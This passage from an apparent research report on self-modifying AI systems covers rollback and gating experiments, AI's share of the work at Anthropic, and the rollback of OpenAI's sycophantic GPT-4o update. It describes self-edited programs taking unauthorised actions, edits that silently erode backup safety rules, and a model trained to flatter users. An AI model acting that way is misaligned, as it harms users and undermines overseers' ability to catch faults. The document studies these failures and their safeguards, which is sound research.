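Which version the editors revise affects how quickly they repair an unsafe program. The researchers started from 42 programs that had become unsafe in earlier runs and let their original editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) work on them for six generations. When the editors revised the failed version, 14 of the 42 lineages were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they revised the founder. When the editors had results from half as many tests, 20 lineages were still unsafe after revising the failed version and 4 after revising the founder.

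A likely reason is that an editor looking at the failed program repeats its mistaken assumption, whereas the founder still contains the missing check. Most of the advantage came from Qwen3 Coder. More capable editors hardly needed it, since GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from the failed versions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 41.

In the consent task, about as many lineages became unsafe at some point when the editors always revised the founder (63 of 72) as when they revised the current version (61), but far fewer were unsafe at the end (7, compared with 48). Among the 42 failed programs, editing the founder produced a correct running version in 212 of 252 generations. Running the founder until a repair passed kept a correct version running in all 252, even though the editor was still revising the failed code. A company can therefore let the editor start from whichever version gives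 the best results, as long as it runs only a version that passes.

### What the safer rules cost

A company could avoid all these failures by never changing the founding program, but it would give up every improvement. To measure how much improvement is lost to safety, the researchers followed 288 lineages for 12 generations under several rules and calculated how much less each final program cost to run than its founder.

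| Rule | Fully correct at the end, out of 288 | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version, with full testing only from generation 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder, with full testing only from generation 4 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full testing from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

The two rules that always ended with a correct program kept most of the savings. Part of the larger saving in the first row came from skipping checks that the program needed. Blocking unauthorised actions kept every program safe, but some of them still failed to complete permitted work.

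These savings exclude the cost of testing. If a company used each version for only one batch of work, testing would cost more than it saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost under validated rollback, including testing, was about 65% of the cost of running the founder. The savings also depend on the starting point, because half of the founders did more checking than they needed to. In the experiments with existing software, the typical correct program saved only about 17% compared with a program that made a single proper check for each request.

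Pressure to save money explains part of the drift. When the researchers asked for cheaper programs in the consent task and each edit started from the current version, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one reduced its cost. But Qwen3 Coder also produced lasting failures when the researchers asked only for clearer code and ignored cost when choosing among the versions that passed. In those runs the model's rewriting introduced the fault, and selecting on a different measure would not have prevented it.

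### What rollback needs

Validated rollback works only if the system has a preserved version to return to, a test that reflects current conditions, and permission to replace the running version or to stop if no version passes the test.

Preserving a version can be difficult because an agent often changes more than one file. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new setting doesn't record the old one, so the agent can undo the change only if it first saved the number 30. If there was no limit before, undoing the change means deleting the setting. The researchers had a language model write 600 changes to an agent's settings, tools and other parts, along with instructions for reversing each one. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 failed a reversal test. Most failed because the model had no way to express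 the reversal, such as putting a sequence of processing steps back in its original order. With richer commands, the model wrote working instructions for 142 of the 143 changes that had needed them.

Removing one bad change is harder than restoring a complete saved copy, because later changes may build on it. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent write down skills from its own work and read them when writing new ones. Its success rate on 50 computer tasks rose to 62.3% after three rounds, then fell to 50.0% after five. Deleting the eight skills the researchers had identified as harmful recovered 1.7 of the lost 12.3 points. Also deleting every skill derived from those eight recovered 6.7 points. This required a record of which skills the agent had read when it wrote each new one, which existing skill libraries don't keep.

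Shang and colleagues tested only deletions, so their experiment doesn't support their conclusion that no later operation can recover the rest of the loss. Restoring a saved copy of the collection from the third round would bring back exactly the skills that had scored 62.3%, though the agent would lose anything useful it had learned since. The individual figures are also uncertain, since 1.7 points is less than one task out of 50, and they measure task success rather than safety.

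A preserved version can't be assumed safe until it passes a current test. Zhang and colleagues examined the most recent program in each of the 72 histories that had passed all the old tests, and found that 20 of these programs were unsafe under the new rules. The success-story algorithm would have caught them only if violating permissions also lowered the reward. The locked copies in Harris's model avoid the problem only because their fitness never changes.

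A person or program other than the agent must also be able to enforce the result. *PACE* (2026) describes an agent, based on a small language model, that can rewrite much of its own program but can't edit or delete the functions that call the model. If an edit passes a first test but lowers accuracy in a fuller evaluation, the system can undo it. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new rules for itself but have an external program decide which ones to keep. A rule stays on trial until it fixes the problem that prompted it without making protected cases much worse. The program also retests all active rules together, because rules that help individually can interfere with one another.

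The authority may have to extend over other evaluators too. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a language model to review proposed changes to a prompt, but simple mechanical checks can reject a change whatever the model concludes. These checks limit the number of edits, look for added commands to use tools, and make sure the output keeps its required format. They rejected or reversed changes 13 times in about 50 rounds. Some of those changes may have been harmless, since exceeding a limit on edits isn't a fault in itself.

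The last requirement is a safe way to stop. When Zhang and colleagues invalidated every archived program in 24 histories, including the founder, the editor produced a working repair after one generation in 23 of them and after two in the other. While waiting for the slower repair, a system that kept its incumbent ran an unsafe program, which a system that could pause avoided. Pausing is acceptable for a coding assistant, but some systems, such as a program that controls a ventilator, can't stop safely. They would need a simple backup, which their makers would also have to test.

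### What a gate can miss

Rollback begins only when a test finds a fault, but a system can lose some protections without behaving differently at first. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied this problem in agents with several overlapping safety rules. For example, an agent that stores login details for several people might have to label each password with its owner, check that the password belongs to the requester, check which account it has logged into, and never act for anyone else. As long as one remaining rule is enough to prevent misuse, deleting another barely changes the test results. A gate that compares the versions before and after the deletion will therefore choose between them mainly on task performance.

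The researchers proposed deleting one rule at a time over eight generations and recorded which deletions different gates allowed. They then gave the surviving instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, as a company might when switching to a cheaper one.

| Gate | Runs that lost protection under the original model | Password misuse under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any version that completes more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
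| Also test each version for harm 120 times | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Also test each version with each remaining rule removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 4% |

The harm tests prevented immediate danger but did not prevent the loss of backup rules. In five of the six runs that used these tests as a gate, deleting one more rule would have left the agent unprotected. The new, weaker model relied mostly on the labels that named each password's owner, so it could not use some rules interchangeably as the original model could. Under two stronger models, the loss of backup rules made little difference.

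More thorough measurement can even speed up the loss of protection. In a second environment, So and colleagues made one rule lower the share of tasks completed by about 15 percentage points, and used a gate that accepted only statistically significant improvements. All six runs kept their protection with 20 tasks per comparison, but all six lost it with 40, because the gate could then detect that deleting the rule improved performance.

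One way to prevent unsafe changes is to make the safety rules uneditable. When the researchers restored the original safety text after every edit in four runs, the weaker model misused passwords in about 2% of cases. But changes to the surrounding text can still affect how a model interprets the rules, as a small number of failures with GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, illustrate. GEPA left the password rules unchanged word for word in three runs, but in two of them it added an instruction to log in with the stored passwords. The weaker model then misused a password in 2 of 40 trials with one of these prompts and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original prompt.

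The experiments by So and colleagues used only two environments, and the researchers planted most of the deletions. Their results therefore show what gates fail to detect, but don't measure how often agents discard their own safeguards.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. They construct a proposed program that runs the gate on its own code, then works if the gate rejects it and fails if the gate accepts it. As with Rice's theorem, a gate can still reject every bad change if it also rejects some good ones.

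Another result from Moser and colleagues matters more in practice. If a gate tests each program for a limited time, it can guarantee improvement only within that limit. They construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score on the limited test and lowers the true score. For example, a coding assistant that the company tests on one-hour tasks could improve at them every night while getting worse at projects that take a week. Validated rollback would not help, because every version would pass the test.

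### What restored code leaves undone

The permission study is a favourable case for reversal because its tasks are narrow, the researchers wrote down exactly which actions each program may take, and they assumed that the tests applied those rules correctly. A company that wants its assistant to give honest advice has no such complete specification, so it can't tell as reliably whether an archived version is safe to restore. The results were mixed in simulated airline and shop conversations. After a customer withdrew permission, the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 63 of 672 cases before any optimisation and in 57 of 672 after six generations, so there is no sign that rewriting made this failure more common.

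The editors and tests also stayed fixed. If a system could rewrite either, restoring an old program might leave a biased editor or a weakened test in place, and the same fault could return. Gong and colleagues therefore want the system's history to include changes to updaters and evaluators.

New faults can appear even with a fixed editor. Chen and colleagues found little research that tests a repaired agent again after it resumes changing itself. The longest histories in the permission study provide some evidence. In one, the system always used current tests to choose its program, yet independent tests showed that the program was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe again after 93. The four programs were all different, so the system had introduced a new fault rather than brought back the old one. The independent tests found that eight of the 48 histories were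 unsafe at some point.

Checking only the final program can also miss harm that earlier versions did. In one set of 66 histories with Claude Sonnet 4.5, all ended with a correct program, but 39 had run an unsafe one along the way. These tests were simulated, so unauthorised actions had no consequences. In real use, an unsafe program might have published a private document or sent a payment, and restoring the founder would not undo either.

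## What is observed in AI companies and deployed models

AI companies already use their models to write software for building later models, while staff, tests and customers influence which versions stay in service. Commercial AI is therefore shaped by both the models' own computation and outside selection, though people still take part in both. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish.

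### How much of the work the models do

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that its maker, Anthropic, merged into its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's records miss some of Claude's lines, and other programs generated some of the rest, so people typed less than a fifth of the total.

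The number of lines of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how much it shapes its successors, because a one-line change to how training scores answers could alter the next model more than a thousand lines of code for a billing page. Output per engineer is also a doubtful measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

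Claude also checks this work. An automated reviewer based on Claude reads proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Another Claude model judges whether coding sessions succeeded. If the author and the reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer will miss the mistakes it causes. Human review is a partial safeguard, but it has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code so quickly.

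Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company used a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3, where people direct the AI closely, or at AL4.

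At AL5, a system would, by itself, find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Anthropic says Claude has not reached this level in any area it measured.

Much of the supervision is automatic. About 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. A monitor examined each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 out of over a billion during the month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. Nobody counts the unsafe actions that both systems miss, so their number is unknown.

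Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to its employees'. These evaluators could test a sample of the actions that the monitors allowed, to estimate roughly how many the monitors should have caught.

### What people still decide

No publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because a model can write most of the code for a project that someone else chose. The finding doesn't rule out an undisclosed system that does more.

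One of Anthropic's experiments shows how research work is currently divided between people and AI. The problem was whether a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores ran from 0% (the weak model's own performance) to 100% (the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

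The company has also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. For each, it showed a model the work up to that point and asked for a suggestion. A second model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for an earlier model. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the second model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

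Who came up with an idea matters more for drift than who wrote the code. If a company's staff think of a new training method and Claude writes the program, the next model will mostly reflect the staff's intentions, along with any errors in the program. If Claude also suggests the method, its biases can also enter the next model through that choice. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, or on how much computing power companies give to AI-directed experiments.

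They also warn that research agents inside a company have an insider's access to its code, data and models. Someone who took control of one could subtly influence later models. An agent's own mistake could presumably affect later models through the same access.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

The newest estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

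METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it considers this number very uncertain. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But no comparable company did the same research without Claude, so the size of AI's contribution can only be inferred. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

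Employees' own estimates are higher and less reliable. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In informal polls in October, estimates were as high as twelve times. METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the whole company's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already cited its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

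Outsiders can't check much of METR's analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but he defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to speed up.

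If METR is right, the time between comparable improvements has roughly halved, so people have about half as long to find an inherited fault before the company builds on it. But faster improvement on tasks with checkable answers is not the same as drift, since a lineage's test scores and its behaviour towards users could change at very different rates. Anthropic describes a possible future in which rare misbehaviour in today's models compounds as models build their successors, but it presents no measurement of whether this has begun.

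### Who selects

A commercial model goes through several kinds of selection before and after its release. In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and updates to the model make the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Staff then choose among finished candidates using benchmarks, their own impressions and trials with users. After release, customers decide how much to use the model, and the company decides how long to keep it running.

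Revenue from current models helps to fund the training of later ones. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before it sells shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use. Anthropic's early focus on coding attracted many of these businesses. Revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and computing power is the company's largest expense. Customers who pay for good code therefore help to fund this training, and give the company a reason to make later models good at code too.

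Revenue is an imperfect guide to usefulness. Suppose two versions of the coding assistant do a job equally well, but one uses twice as many tokens at the same price per token. That version earns twice as much for the job, at least until customers compare bills, so it can look more successful even if nobody intended this.

Selection also acts on the companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves itself, the core of the business plan. On his reading, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Hendrycks expected competition to push companies in this direction, though what a company tells investors about its plans is weaker evidence than a change in what it lets its models do.

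### How user ratings made GPT-4o more flattering

The best-documented case of selection changing a model's behaviour for the worse comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

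OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its deployed models. The company starts with a base model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score answers on correctness, safety, whether users like them and other qualities. The weight of each signal determines which answers the training reinforces. Staff test many small changes to this process separately, then combine the ones they want into a single model.

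The April update combined changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless separately can together make a model more flattering, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main training signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. Users' ratings start with no weight, and two changes each add 20 percentage points. After either change alone, the ratings count for 20% of the total and the main signal for the rest, so the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. After both, the ratings count for 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then makes flattery more likely, even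 though the main signal and the users still give each answer the same scores.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets the model use information from earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts compares the update with a model trained the same way without the new signal, so the thumbs data are a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown. The shorter and earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

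### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, the update went through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in use | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | These did not track sycophancy |
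| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and amount of use | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test required for release measured it, and the company had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style. Management released the model because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

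The user trial could not independently check the new reward signal, because both relied on user approval. Training had made the model better at earning approval, so it did well in the trial. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using hidden tests that played no part in selection. A similar test for ChatGPT would have checked whether the model contradicts users who are wrong, without asking those users to score it.

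The ratings also came too early. A user who has just been encouraged to follow a bad plan may press the thumbs-up button, and learn how the plan turned out only weeks later, when nobody asks for a rating. OpenAI has said it will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with advice whose results users eventually see, but less with flattery they never recognise.

### How OpenAI reversed the update

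By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the unintended behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

The sycophancy was in the model's weights, and the company replaced them all instead of trying to remove that one tendency. It could do this because it had kept the old version and could still run it. Detecting the problem and deploying the old weights took time, during which the sycophantic model was serving a product with 500 million weekly users. Restoring the old weights did not help anyone who had already acted on the sycophantic model's advice.

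OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced than the update, which doesn't mean that it never flattered anyone. The company also changed the evaluator. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems, even if they were hard to quantify and the user trial looked good. Without such a change, the same reward signals could have produced the same fault in the next update.

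This case shows that external selection can push a commercial model towards flattery strongly enough for the public to notice. The model contributed to the shift, since training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, but OpenAI's staff chose the signals, combined the changes and approved the release. The shift also came in a single update, whereas drift in the full sense would build up over many. A slower change would have been harder to catch, because each version would have seemed much like the last.

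### When users kept a model in service

Users influenced GPT-4o's survival more directly in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some described the older model as a friend or companion. Within days, OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers.

In April, users' ratings had affected the model's behavior. In August, users' attachment to an existing model affected whether it kept running, even though its maker considered the replacement better. In this report's terms, their attachment had raised the model's fitness. The people who complained may not have represented most users, because those who don't mind a change seldom tell the company.

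Users who defended GPT-4o may have valued its warmth, its style or simply its familiarity. OpenAI had removed the sycophantic update in April, so the users' support doesn't show that they wanted that update back. Nor does it show that GPT-4o acted to preserve itself. Selection doesn't depend on the users' reasons. If people defend models that they feel close to, such models will tend to stay in service longer, whether or not anyone designed them to create that feeling.

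Users' attachment may also make rollback harder. OpenAI withdrew the April update after only a few days of general use. If a fault takes months to discover, some users may by then be fond of the behaviour that the company needs to remove. Even if tests show that the earlier version is safer, the company will still have to persuade its customers to accept it.

After its return to service, GPT-4o could keep running without becoming the starting point for any new model, like an archived program that a system runs but never edits. Any influence on later models would then have to come through other routes, such as conversations the company used as training data or a decision by staff to imitate the qualities people had missed.

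### Models that the public never receives

A company may finish a model, find in internal tests that it doesn't reliably stay within the limits set for it, and shelve the release. Even if that model never reaches the public, it can still shape later ones.

This stops the model from spreading among customers, but the company still has to decide which model to build from next. If it trains later models from the same base model, the rejected version is a side branch of the lineage. If it trains the rejected version further, that version becomes a parent of later models. The permission experiments similarly separated the decision about which program to run from the decision about which to edit.

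Whether a successor inherits the fault depends on where it arose. If reinforcement learning taught the shelved model to exceed its limits, going back to the base model would remove that behavior, although training with the same reward signals could bring it back. If the tendency came from the base model, every model trained from it would start with the same problem. Staff might also use an unreleased model to write code or training data, and it could then influence successors that share none of its weights.

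Outsiders can see that a company did not release a model, but they usually can't see which stored version the company used next, what data it reused or which tests the replacement had to pass. Without those records, they can't tell whether the company ended that line of development or only withheld one model from the public.
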